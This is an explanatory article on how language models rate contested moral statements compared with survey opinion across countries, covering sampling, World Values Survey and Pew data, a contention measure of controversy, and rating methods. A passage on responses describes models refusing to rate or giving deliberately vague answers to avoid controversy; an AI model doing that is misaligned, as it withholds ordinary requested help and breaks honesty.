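# Cultural bias in language model opinions: how a statement's controversy in each country affects ratings

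## What does it mean for a language model to rate a contested statement?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that produce text from patterns in a very large body of writing. People ask them moral questions, such as whether abortion is wrong or divorce is acceptable. Opinions on these questions differ within and between countries, and a statement that splits one population evenly may cause little disagreement in another. In research on this subject, cultural bias means that a model's answers fit the values of some populations better than those of others. Researchers usually look for it by giving a model survey questions and comparing its ratings (the numbers or options it returns) with people's answers.

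### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Developers make these systems in two stages, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model*. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the model until it is good at predicting how documents such as books, news articles, code and forum threads continue. The result is a base model, which Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, *The persona selection model*, likens to a very sophisticated autocomplete engine. A base model can act as a crude assistant if someone formats the text as a dialogue and lets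 the model complete the assistant's part. In post-training, the developer uses such dialogues to adjust the model further, making helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful ones less probable. Nearly all chatbot users interact with the resulting fine-tuned model.

Base and fine-tuned models can respond very differently to survey questions. A base model continues a questionnaire item with whatever tends to follow such items in its training text, which could be an answer or the next question. A fine-tuned model produces what its training has made probable for an assistant, which may be a paragraph of caveats with no number in it.

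The software picks each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose the token "10" has a probability of 0.6 after a question, and "9" and "5" have 0.2 each. Asking the question a hundred times will give about sixty 10s, twenty 9s and twenty 5s. The shares of each answer make up the model's answer distribution. The temperature setting controls how strongly the pick favours the most probable token, and at temperature 0 the software should always pick that token.

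Even at temperature 0, answers vary in practice. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to a Chinese model, Qwen3-235B, and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. The texts differed because the number of requests the server handles together changes the order in which it adds up numbers, and the resulting rounding differences can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. When the engineers removed that dependence, all 1,000 texts came out the same. A one-digit rating is unlikely to change in this way unless two numbers are almost tied, but many current assistants write out their reasoning before they reply, and a small difference can grow as they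 do.

### Value-laden statements

"The Earth is flat" is a factual statement, so it can be settled by evidence, and the answer is the same in every country. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how six models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, rated it on a scale from −2 to 2. All six ratings were between −1.91 and −2. For the reversed statement, that the Earth is not flat, five ratings were 1.98 or above and the sixth was 1.

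A value-laden statement is a claim whose acceptance depends on moral, political or religious values and not on facts alone. The standard example in this research comes from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. Its interviewers read out a list of actions, including stealing property, cheating on taxes, taking a bribe, prostitution and homosexuality, and ask whether each one "can always be justified, never be justified, or something in between" (wording from EMERGE, a catalogue of survey measures at the University of California San Diego). People answer on a scale from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"), according to Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025). Facts can influence someone's answer but can't establish which answer is right.

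A statement about what people value is factual, even when the value itself is contested. "Homosexuality is never justifiable" is value-laden, but "Most people in Jordan say that homosexuality is never justifiable" is factual, and a model would be wrong to deny it. The two are easy to confuse because a prompt such as "How would a typical Jordanian answer?" is a request for information that looks like a request for a rating.

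### The surveys that supply the human answers

The World Values Survey began in 1981 and has covered almost 120 societies, using a standard questionnaire and a representative national sample in each. Most of the model research uses its seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022, so the human baseline in many comparisons is several years older than the models. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, a German social science archive, lists 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories for that wave. An eighth wave started in January 2024 and is planned to run until 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey* page.

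The World Values Survey interviews residents aged 18 or over who live in private households, whatever their nationality, citizenship or language. According to its documentation, national teams aim for an effective sample of 1,200 people, or 1,000 where the population is under two million, and at least 1,500 in large and diverse countries such as China, Brazil and the United States. Most interviews are face to face. Each team has to translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks, so speakers of smaller languages may have to answer in a second language.

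A country average on the 1 to 10 item is a weighted mean of the answers, with extra weight for people from groups that the sample underrepresents. If person *i* gave the answer *x* and carries the weight *w*, the average is the sum of all the products *w* × *x* divided by the sum of the weights. The average is easy to compare with a model's rating, but it loses some detail about how the answers were spread. The files for the United States (World Values Survey, 2024), Jordan (World Values Survey, 2023), Germany (World Values Survey, 2023) and Singapore (World Values Survey) list how many people chose each point on the homosexuality item. The figures below are unweighted counts, so they describe the people in the files and only roughly describe the four populations. The averages leave out people who gave no answer.

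| Country | Chose 1 (never) | Chose 5 | Chose 10 (always) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 89.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.3 |
| Singapore | 46.3% | 17.1% | 8.2% | 3.4 |
| United States | 17.1% | 16.6% | 34.8% | 6.5 |
| Germany | 10.1% | 9.9% | 55.4% | 7.9 |

Jordan's average of 1.3 represents its respondents fairly well, but the American average of 6.5 represents very few of theirs. Only about 8% of American respondents chose 6 or 7, while more than half chose one end of the scale or the other. A model that answered 6 or 7 would closely match the American mean but give a rating that few Americans chose.

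The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, runs the other surveys that come up often. *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 28,333 adults outside the United States in the first half of 2025, and on separate panels of Americans. Outside the United States, interviewers spoke to people by phone in most of the richer countries and face to face in places such as India, Kenya and Brazil. Pew's *Methodology* (2026) describes another round of national samples in spring 2026.

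Pew asks respondents whether a behaviour is morally unacceptable, morally acceptable or not a moral issue, so a country's figure is the share of people who chose an answer, whereas the 1 to 10 scale gives an average. In Australia, 43% of adults said that gambling is not a moral issue, a view they could not have expressed on the 1 to 10 scale.

Pew's results also show that a statement can be value-laden without being much disputed. For example, 90% of adults in the United States and 92% in both Indonesia and Turkey call extramarital affairs wrong, a judgement that rests only on values. Deciding whether a statement is disputed in a given population therefore requires a separate definition.

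### Country, culture and language

Surveys sample countries, while studies of language models are often about cultures and frequently vary the language of the prompt. A country, a culture and a language can easily cover different groups of people.

A country is a territory whose residents a polling firm can sample. A culture is the set of values and customs shared by a group, which may be smaller than a country or spread across several. People of the same religion can hold different views in different countries, and religious groups within one country can disagree. Evans and colleagues found that 93% of Muslims in Indonesia consider abortion morally wrong, compared with a third of Muslims in Israel. Among Americans, 59% of Protestants and 34% of Catholics said that homosexuality is wrong.

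Language is an even worse guide, because a question typed in English could come from countries whose publics disagree widely. Among countries where English is an official or everyday language, the share of adults who call homosexuality morally unacceptable is 96% in Nigeria, 80% in Kenya, 39% in the United States, 16% in the United Kingdom and 15% in Australia, according to the Pew Research Center's country table. The range is narrower for Spanish, with 7% in Spain, 19% in Argentina and 24% in Mexico. Conversely, Canada is one country with several languages. The Pew Research Center (2025) interviewed 1,024 Canadian adults in English or French, weighted them by gender, age, education and region, and reported them as one country.

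Despite these problems, many researchers knowingly use language as a stand-in for culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) calls it the field's dominant proxy and explains that every prompt is in some language, whereas a user's country, institutions and beliefs are included only if someone adds them. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) pairs each of 20 countries with one main language, choosing languages used mostly in a single country where possible. This precaution is sensible but does little for Nigeria, where English is the official language and the language of the survey. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) acknowledges that for Nigeria it cannot separate the effect of language from the effect of naming the country.

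Some evidence also suggests that models do not reliably infer a country from a language. *CULEMO* (2025) tested how well models judge emotional reactions in different cultures. Adding the country's name to the prompt improved GPT-4's accuracy by 21% in Hindi but only 1% in Spanish. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and they were not asked to rate statements.

### A number, a balanced account or a refusal

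Put the homosexuality item to an assistant and one of three things is likely to come back.

A language model may respond to a contested statement with a number, but no point on the scale is neutral in every country. A 9 is close to what a majority of the German respondents chose and far from what almost all the Jordanian respondents chose. A seemingly safe 5 matches the answers of only 14 of the 1,203 people in the Jordanian data.

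A model may also reply with a balanced account, which sets out what different people believe and gives no rating. Developers encourage this. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its model should behave, lists balanced perspectives on controversial topics as a default behaviour, which businesses that build on the model can switch off. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook so ChatGPT can engage with more controversial topics* quotes a similar aim from OpenAI's rules, "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". The same rules give an unequivocal yes as a good reply to the question of whether Black lives matter. So someone has to decide beforehand which questions have more than one respectable answer, and people in different countries would decide differently. A reader in Amman who gets two evenly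 weighted sides on homosexuality is given the impression that the matter is open, but nine in ten of the Jordanian respondents did not treat it that way. Whether the model should follow them is a separate, ethical question.

The last possibility is a refusal, in which the model declines to rate or discuss the statement. This avoids taking a side, but Anthropic considers that a model can unfairly favour certain views by refusing to engage with some arguments altogether. In its constitution, Anthropic also treats giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

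Instructions can change which of the three a user gets. The constitution distinguishes a sincere assertion, which presents a claim as true in the first person, from a performative one, which both sides understand is not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. A user who writes "Rate this statement" invites a sincere assertion, while one who writes "Answer as a 50-year-old woman in Jordan would" invites a performative one. If the model answers the second prompt with a 1, a researcher learns little about how it would rate the statement without a persona.

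### What "opinion" means for a model

Calling a model's usual rating its opinion can mislead. In this research, "opinion" means a pattern in the model's output, where its ratings of a statement cluster somewhere on the scale across many repeats and several wordings. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that models' survey answers depend strongly on the order and labelling of the options, so the cluster can be loose.

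Researchers disagree about whether anything like belief lies behind the regularity. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that training aims throughout at predicting tokens, so if a model has implicit beliefs, they are about the statistics of tokens and not the world. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test the question experimentally and conclude that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, because an inferred belief helps to predict what they output. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) sets the general question aside and infers from a model's choices the priorities that would explain them. The factor that a model names as most important only partly matches the inferred one, which is a reason for caution about assuming that any self-report, including a rating, shows what drives the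 model's other output.

Two other accounts address whose opinion a rating might express. Marks and colleagues see the assistant as a character that the underlying model simulates, somewhat as an author writes a part. On that view, it is risky to credit the model itself with beliefs or values but reasonable to discuss those of the character, which the developer has done much to shape. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) borrows Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" of public opinion. On this account, the model puts into words what "one says", without conviction or lived experience. What "one says" varies from place to place, for example between Lagos and Stockholm.

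The ratings can be studied without settling any of this. If an assistant returns 9 in 95 of 100 runs, a user in Jordan will almost certainly see a 9, whatever is happening inside the model. One question is whose assumptions the 9 reflects, which could be those of a particular country, the people who wrote most of the training text, the developer, or no actual population. Another is whether the model's answers account for the statement being disputed in some places and settled in others. These questions need separate answers, because a model could rate the statement as a German would and still report accurately how Jordanians answer, or it could return a 5 everywhere and treat every country as evenly split.

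## Why is a statement controversial in one country and settled in another?

People call a statement controversial when neighbours argue about it, and also when whole countries take opposite sides. Most early software for detecting controversial topics blurred this distinction further by treating controversy as a single worldwide quantity. Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan (2017), in *Is Climate Change Controversial?*, objected that a topic is controversial only for some stated population. They proposed a measure called contention, based on the probability that two people picked at random from the population hold conflicting views.

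### How contention works

Each person in the population either takes a stance on the topic, such as agreeing or disagreeing, or takes none, perhaps because they have never heard of it. In the practical version of the measure, nobody holds more than one stance, and every stance conflicts with every other. People without a stance conflict with nobody, but they still count as part of the population.

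Suppose we draw two people at random, putting the first back before drawing the second. If a share *p* of the population agrees and a share *q* disagrees, the chance of drawing someone who agrees and then someone who disagrees is *p* × *q*. The opposite order is equally likely, so the chance of a conflict is 2 × *p* × *q*. With more than two stances, we calculate twice the product of the shares for each pair of stances and add the results.

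This probability can never reach 1. Even in an evenly split population, the second person has a 50% chance of sharing the first person's view. With *k* stances the highest possible value is (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is a half for two stances and two thirds for three. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues divide by this maximum so that the score always runs from 0 to 1. For two stances, dividing by a half gives:

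contention = 4 × (share for) × (share against)

The contention score is 1 when the population splits evenly and 0 when everyone with a view agrees. It changes slowly near an even split and quickly near consensus. A 60/40 split scores 0.96 and a 70/30 split 0.84, but a 90/10 split scores only 0.36. The score therefore separates a real dispute from near-consensus more clearly than it separates a tie from a modest majority.

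### The same statement in several countries

A statement can be controversial globally but largely settled in most countries. Suppose 90% of people agree with a statement in country A, 60% in country B and 5% in country C, and everyone else disagrees. The statement's controversy scores are 0.36, 0.96 and 0.19. If a researcher pools the three countries with equal weight, about 52% of people agree and 48% disagree, which gives a score of 0.999. That is close to the maximum, even though 90% of people in A agree with the statement and 95% in C disagree.

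Real surveys contain similar cases. The table applies the formula to answers about homosexuality in Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), which covers 25 countries surveyed in 2025. The table counts "morally acceptable" and "not a moral issue" as one stance and "morally unacceptable" as the other.

| Country | Acceptable or not a moral issue | Unacceptable | Contention |
|---|---|---|---|
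| Sweden | 94% | 5% | 0.19 |
| United States | 60% | 39% | 0.94 |
| South Korea | 44% | 56% | 0.99 |
| Nigeria | 4% | 96% | 0.15 |

The four countries score 0.99 when pooled with equal weight. That score doesn't show that Swedes and Nigerians each have a settled view, or that the two views are opposite. The contrast is unusually sharp in these four countries. Across all 25 countries, the pooled score is 0.87. Only South Korea, the United States and South Africa score above 0.9 on their own, while ten countries score below 0.5. Seven of those ten lean heavily towards acceptance, and the other three, Indonesia, Nigeria and Turkey, lean heavily against it.

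Giving every country equal weight is also a choice. Sweden then counts as much as Nigeria, which has far more people, and weighting by population would give a different pooled score.

### Disagreement within countries and difference between them

The arithmetic separates the two things that a pooled score mixes together. If everyone takes one of two stances, then:

pooled contention = average contention within the countries + 4 × variance of the countries' shares

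The variance is the average squared distance between each country's share of agreement and the overall share. The first term measures disagreement within countries, and the second measures differences between them. In the invented example, each term contributes about 0.50, so each accounts for half the apparent controversy.

A statement can be high on either one alone, as some of Pew's other results demonstrate.

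| Behaviour and countries | Average contention within each country | Contention when pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling: Mexico, Argentina, South Africa | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Homosexuality: Sweden, Nigeria | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Extramarital affairs: United States, Indonesia, Turkey | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Mexico, Argentina and South Africa are each divided almost evenly over gambling, with 49% or 50% calling it unacceptable, so people disagree within each country but the countries barely differ from one another. Sweden and Nigeria show the reverse pattern, with little disagreement within each country but a very large gap between them. Affairs score low in both columns because all three publics condemn them.

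The choice of countries also affects how much they appear to disagree. In Indonesia, 89% of people call gambling wrong, compared with only 29% in the United States, so a wider sample would show a good deal more difference between countries than those three, where the dispute looks purely domestic.

### Who has a stance?

People without a stance can lower the score considerably. If a share *n* of the population has no stance, the score is the contention among everyone else multiplied by (1 − *n*) squared, because two randomly drawn people can disagree only if both have a stance. For the 2016 American presidential election, Dori-Hacohen and colleagues calculated a contention of 0.89 among voters. An estimated 41.1% of eligible people did not vote, and counting them as having no stance reduced the score to 0.31. Few observers would call that election uncontroversial, and not voting is a poor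 sign of having no opinion, so the lower score probably reflects turnout more than agreement.

Surveys raise the same difficulty. When Pew asked Israelis about abortion, 31% called it acceptable or not a moral issue, 40% called it unacceptable, and 26% volunteered that it depends on the situation. Contention is 0.50 if "it depends" counts as no stance, 0.93 if it counts as a third stance, and 0.91 if those people are left out. The American and Australian surveys did not include this response, so comparisons with those countries are less certain.

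Grouping the answers differently can also make a statement look controversial. In Sweden, 67% call homosexuality morally acceptable and 27% say it is not a moral issue. Treating these as conflicting stances would raise Sweden's score from 0.19 to 0.68, although neither group objects to homosexuality. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Where stances lie on a spectrum, they suggest replacing the yes-or-no test of conflict with a degree of conflict between 0 and 1. On the World Values Survey's 1 to 10 scale, for example, a 1 and a 10 would conflict fully, while a 5 and a 6 would hardly conflict at all.

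### Scientists, the public and a photograph of a dress

Controversy can also differ between groups within a country. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues used two Pew surveys from 2014 that put 13 science-related questions to about 2,000 American adults and 3,700 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Offshore drilling, fracking and biofuel were similarly contentious in both groups. Evolution, climate change and the use of animals in research divided the public much more than the scientists, so scientists who insist that "there is no controversy" are right about their colleagues but not about the public. On evolution, 98% of the scientists said that humans and other living things have evolved, while 31% of the public said that living things have always existed in their present form.

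Controversy can also differ between places within one electorate. The 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union had a contention of 1.00 among British voters as a whole, but only 0.16 in Gibraltar, where 95.9% voted to remain.

High contention alone does not make a topic controversial in the everyday sense. In 2015, millions of people argued online about whether a photographed dress was black and blue or white and gold. Contention in one large poll was 0.88, close to that of the 2016 election, but almost nothing depended on the answer. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues therefore propose importance as a second dimension, and illustrate it with data from iSideWith, a website where Americans answer political questions and rate how much each one matters to them. Gun control and abortion were high in both contention and importance. Incentives for trucks to use alternative fuels divided users but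 ranked low in importance, while preserving national parks mattered somewhat to users and divided them little.

The second dimension, importance, is a hypothesis supported by some examples. The data came from people who chose to visit a political website, and the paper gives no formula for combining the two dimensions. Still, importance may explain some national differences that contention does not. Mexico and South Africa have almost the same contention score on gambling, but the scores do not measure how much people in either country care about it.

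### Why countries differ

Surveys describe these differences better than they explain them, because most compare countries at one moment, and a country's religion, laws and politics have usually shaped each other for generations.

The number of religious believers in a country only partly explains which statements are controversial there. Religious diversity produces controversy only where the groups' teachings or habits differ on the subject. In Nigeria, Christians and Muslims largely agree about homosexuality, which 98% of Christians and 93% of Muslims call unacceptable. They disagree more about alcohol, which 82% of Muslims and 42% of Christians call unacceptable, and contention on that question is 0.87. People who share a religion can also hold different views in different countries. Only 7% of Swedish Christians object to homosexuality, a smaller share than the 13% of Americans with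 no religion who do.

Gender and education can also divide opinion within a country. According to the Pew Research Center, 40% of Greek men and 20% of Greek women call homosexuality wrong. In Mexico, 70% of adults without a secondary education object to marijuana, compared with 39% of those who have one.

Party competition can turn a moral difference into a political one. Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (2026) reports that 59% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats in the United States call homosexuality wrong, and that the parties differ by 26 points on pornography and 20 on divorce. Republicans are also three times as likely as Democrats to call abortion wrong. When parties take opposite sides, they give their supporters a reason to hold a view and the media a reason to cover it. But people who already disagreed may also have joined different parties, and a single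 survey cannot separate these explanations. The parties are also not solid blocs, since Republicans are split fairly evenly on homosexuality, 59 to 41.

The effect of law is less clear. A court ruling or a new statute can make a practice familiar and take it off the political agenda, or it can give opponents something to organise against. Anders and Shudak (2016), in *Criteria for Controversy*, pointed out that abortion, gun ownership and same-sex marriage all had constitutional protection in the United States, yet Americans still disputed them. Opinion can also change before the law does. In the Gallup polls that Dori-Hacohen and colleagues analysed, American support for same-sex marriage passed 50% around 2012, three years before the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide. Contention peaked as support crossed that mark, then began to fall.

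Those polls also show that a settled question can become controversial and then settle on the other side. Fewer than 20% of Americans wanted to legalise marijuana in the early 1970s, so controversy was low. It rose as support grew, then fell once supporters became the majority. Countries where opinion starts out similar can also move in opposite directions. Between 2013 and 2025, the share of Kenyans who call divorce wrong fell from 59% to 30%, while the share of Indians rose from 53% to 65%, mostly because women's views changed. So a rating that suited both countries in 2013 would now suit at most one of them.

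Recent events affect who takes part in a dispute. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues measured contention in Twitter posts before and after the 2016 US election. It was high throughout among posts that took a side, but among all posts it rose on the days of the presidential debates, when a damaging recording of Donald Trump came out, and most of all on election day. The events did little to change the balance between the sides but drew in people who had been posting about other things. Something similar could happen with a moral question when a trial or a scandal puts it in the news, although a yearly survey would probably miss it.

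Taboo and fear can hide disagreement. Missing answers are sometimes a sign of this. In India, 14% of respondents gave no answer on homosexuality, compared with 2% or fewer in most other countries, and Pew did not ask Indians about pornography. Almost every Nigerian respondent answered the homosexuality question, but Nigerian law punishes same-sex relationships, so a respondent who privately sees nothing wrong with them has a good reason to tell an interviewer otherwise. Such answers would make Nigerians appear to agree more than they do. Even a little concealment would matter, because the contention score changes quickly when nearly everyone gives the same answer. If 14% of Nigerians accepted homosexuality instead of 4%, the country's score would be 0.48, three times as high. Pew's figures don't show whether respondents hid their views, so a low score is weaker evidence of agreement in countries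 where dissent is dangerous.

### Evidence from Wikipedia's edit wars

Disputes between Wikipedia editors provide another check, because they arise without a survey interviewer's questions. Yasseri, Spoerri and colleagues (2013), in *The most controversial topics in Wikipedia*, examined ten language editions as they stood in March 2010. They looked for reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change by restoring the earlier text exactly. A single revert often removes vandalism, so they counted only pairs of editors who had each reverted the other.

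Each pair of quarreling editors adds to the article's score the number of edits made to it by the less active of the two. A quarrel between editors with 500 and 400 edits adds 400, but it would add only 20 if the second editor were a newcomer with 20 edits. The calculation leaves out the highest-scoring pair, in case the whole conflict is one personal feud, and multiplies the total by the number of people who have edited the article.

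The resulting lists of the 100 most disputed articles in each language had little in common. Of the English 100, 67 were on none of the German, French or Spanish lists, and only the articles on Jesus and homeopathy were on all four. Many disputes reflected local concerns. Football clubs took up much of the Spanish top ten, and many articles in the Hungarian one were about the country's far right. Homosexuality ranked first on the Czech list and homophobia fifth. But Israel, Adolf Hitler, the Holocaust and God were heavily disputed in Western European, Eastern European and Middle Eastern languages. The broad themes were also similar, with politics, places and religion making up more than half of the 1,000 articles.

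This fits the survey evidence that controversy is largely local, but it measures something different. An article outside the top 100 may still be fiercely disputed, so the lists exaggerate the differences. Editors are volunteers who may be very different from the wider public, and they fight over facts and wording as well as values. A language edition also doesn't represent a single country. People all over the world edit the English edition, which shared more of its disputed articles with the other editions than any of the other three did.

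People can sometimes work together despite a lasting disagreement. *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024) describes earlier research on how the Hindi, Urdu and English editions of Wikipedia treat Kashmir, which both India and Pakistan claim. The articles differed in coverage and organisation, but editors in all three languages tried to follow Wikipedia's neutrality policy.

### What deserves to be called controversial?

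Contention and edit wars both show that people disagree, whatever their reasons. Philosophers of education have long argued about whether disagreement alone makes a question controversial, because teachers must decide which questions to present as open and which answers to teach as correct.

On the behavioural criterion, a question is controversial if a number of people disagree about it. The British philosopher Robert Dearden rejected this view in 1981. If unfounded opposition were enough, he wrote, "even the shape of the Earth becomes at once controversial", and pupils would learn to confuse what is true with what some group believes. His example is less of a problem for a numerical measure, since contention is only 0.04 if 1% of a population thinks that the Earth is flat. But the measure would still rate evolution as controversial in the United States, where almost a third of adults rejected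 it in the 2014 survey. If Dearden is right, unfounded opposition can't make evolution an open question, however many people share it.

He proposed the epistemic criterion instead, under which a question is controversial when "contrary views can be held without those views being contrary to reason". Michael Hand, the criterion's best-known defender, argues that schools exist to make pupils more rational, so they should encourage belief when the evidence and arguments are good enough. A teacher who stays neutral whenever people disagree wrongly implies that a belief needs the support of consensus rather than evidence.

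Hand applies the criterion to moral questions as well as factual ones. In *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?* he concludes that moral objections to homosexuality are rationally indefensible, and that the question is therefore not controversial in his sense. The Pew results would not change this conclusion. On his view, South Korea's contention of 0.99 would mean only that many South Koreans are mistaken, and Nigeria's near-consensus would be on the wrong answer. The epistemic criterion leaves little room for a statement to be controversial in one country and settled in another, because the strength of an argument does not depend on where it is made. Dearden did allow for change over time, since by "reason" he meant the knowledge and standards of proof that people have developed so far.

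The difficulty is who decides what is contrary to reason. Anders and Shudak argue that people acquire knowledge, and learn what counts as evidence, through their relations with others, including the experts they trust. Their own criterion requires that experts actually disagree about an issue and that the issue is prominent in pupils' lives. This works fairly well for plate tectonics but less well for value-laden statements, because people who disagree about divorce or homosexuality often also disagree about whether the relevant expert is a priest, a philosopher or a doctor. Anders and Shudak accept that people always identify authorities from some perspective.

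Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, finds a different gap in Hand's reasoning. Evidence can be good enough to make a belief reasonable without making it unreasonable to deny, so a teacher could argue honestly for one side of an open question. Tillson also accepts a point from Warnick and Smith, who doubt that neutrality does the damage Hand fears. When a teacher withholds the answer to a maths problem, pupils conclude that the teacher wants them to find it, not that there is no answer. Tillson nevertheless keeps the epistemic criterion for claims where being wrong does serious harm, such as whether smoking causes cancer. Hand defends his position again in *Revisited* (2026).

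Another criterion, a political one, treats a moral question as settled when the public values of a liberal democratic state imply an answer, and as controversial otherwise, so the classification would depend on the country. Hand rejects this criterion because a state's values may be wrong, and schools should equip pupils to judge them. Anders and Shudak give the example of divorce, which was once clearly condemned in American public morality, was later disputed and is now largely accepted. Under the political criterion, the right way to teach the subject would have reversed within a few generations, even though no one had discovered a better argument.

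Studies that compare language models with surveys have to use the behavioural sense of "controversial", because surveys measure how many people disagree but cannot establish whose view is reasonable. These studies can test whether a model correctly describes South Koreans as divided over homosexuality and Swedes as not divided. Whether the model should then treat the question as open in South Korea and settled in Sweden is an ethical question that a contention score cannot decide.

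## How is a model's rating measured, and how far can it be trusted?

Researchers have three main ways to get a rating from a language model. They can ask for a number, calculate a score from the probabilities of particular words, or let the model write freely and have a second model judge the text. The same model sometimes agrees with a statement under one method and disagrees with it under another, so a study's findings can depend on which method it used.

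### Asking for a number

The most direct method is to give the model a survey question with its scale and record the number it returns. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) used instructions such as "Say a number from 1 to 4 and nothing else". The result is easy to compare with survey data, but a single answer can be unrepresentative. For instance, a model that usually answers 10 but sometimes 5 when sampled would answer only 10 at temperature 0.

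Libovický put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models from 2023 and 2024 and compared their average answers with those of several countries. The distance between two groups is the squared difference between their average answers to each question, averaged over all questions, with answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Americans and Britons differ by 0.009, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069. Mistral, one of the models, reasoned before answering, and its distance from Americans was 0.022 with random sampling and 0.188 at temperature 0. So depending on the sampling setting, the same model looked either about as close to Americans as another Western public is, or much further from them than Iranians are from Germans.

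The average ratings stabilized after about 100 samples, but the full distributions of answers took several hundred to stabilize. Most earlier studies had collected between one and ten samples. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) reports asking each question 20 times, which may be enough for a model that nearly always gives the same number but not for one whose answers vary more.

### Reading the probabilities

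Some researchers calculate a rating from the model's token probabilities instead of its written answer. Suppose the question is "Is divorce justifiable?" and the model gives the token "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" a probability of 0.02. The relative probability of "Yes" is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02), or 0.75. This produces a graded score without any sampling. But the score leaves out the other 0.92 of the probability, which belongs to other tokens, perhaps the openings of "It depends" or "As an AI".

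The method suited base models, which follow instructions so poorly that their written replies are often impossible to interpret, as *Look at the Text* (2024) explains. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 the name of a country and a topic, such as getting a divorce, followed by opposed judgements such as "right" and "wrong". They then calculated:

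moral score = log (probability of "right" / probability of "wrong")

A positive score means that the model is more likely to continue with approval than with disapproval. Ramezani and Xu averaged the scores from five pairs of judgements, because any one pair could distort the result. This was sensible, because *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (2024) found that the choice of words affected scores more than the style of prompt did.

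A fine-tuned model's first token may not match the answer it writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, asked six assistants from 2023 414 Pew opinion questions. They compared the option with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its written answer. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Many mismatches were refusals, because a model that is about to decline still gives one of the option letters the highest probability. The problem is probably worse for current assistants that reason before they reply, since their first token only begins the reasoning.

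### Judging free text

Few people ask a chatbot for a rating from 1 to 10, so to get closer to ordinary use, researchers can request a blog post, an opinion piece or some advice and have a second model decide which side the text takes. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to classify texts as agreeing with a proposition, disagreeing with it or doing neither. GPT-4's labels matched human judgement in 99% to 100% of cases in a sample of 200.

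The task was fairly easy because the prompts required a clear stance. It is harder to decide which values a subtler text expresses. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) warns that a biased scoring model may attribute the wrong values to a text, and suggests using several. That would reduce the effect of any one model's bias, but not of a bias they all share.

Free text is closest to what users see but hardest to compare with opinion in a country. Labeling a response "agrees" doesn't record the strength of agreement, and the World Values Survey doesn't collect comparable written responses from people.

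### Comparing a model with a country

The simplest comparison is the distance between the model's average rating and the country's, but it can make a model look better than it is. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, the models' answers for every country clustered near the middle of the scale. A country whose average is also near the middle will seem well represented, even if the model would give the same answer for any other country. The paper's measure therefore also accounts for how far the model's answers depart from the global average.

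Correlation across items shows whether a model gives higher ratings to the statements that people in a country rate higher. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. Ramezani and Xu found a correlation of 0.41 between GPT-3's scores and national averages, across 1,028 combinations of country and topic. Correlation doesn't measure the level of the ratings, so a model that rated every statement three points higher than a country did would still correlate perfectly with it. A model can also get a fairly high correlation without distinguishing between countries, just by rating stealing below divorce in all of them.

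The other common approach is to compare whole answer distributions. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, used the Jensen–Shannon distance, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) applies a closely related measure to Asian public opinion. If P is the country's distribution and Q is the model's, we first average the two, option by option, to get a midpoint distribution M. We then measure how far P and Q each lie from M, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and average the two results:

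M = (P + Q) / 2

KL(P, M) = sum over all options of P × log₂(P / M)

Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) points out that it is also symmetric, so the order of the distributions doesn't matter. Durmus and colleagues subtract the distance from 1 to get a similarity score.

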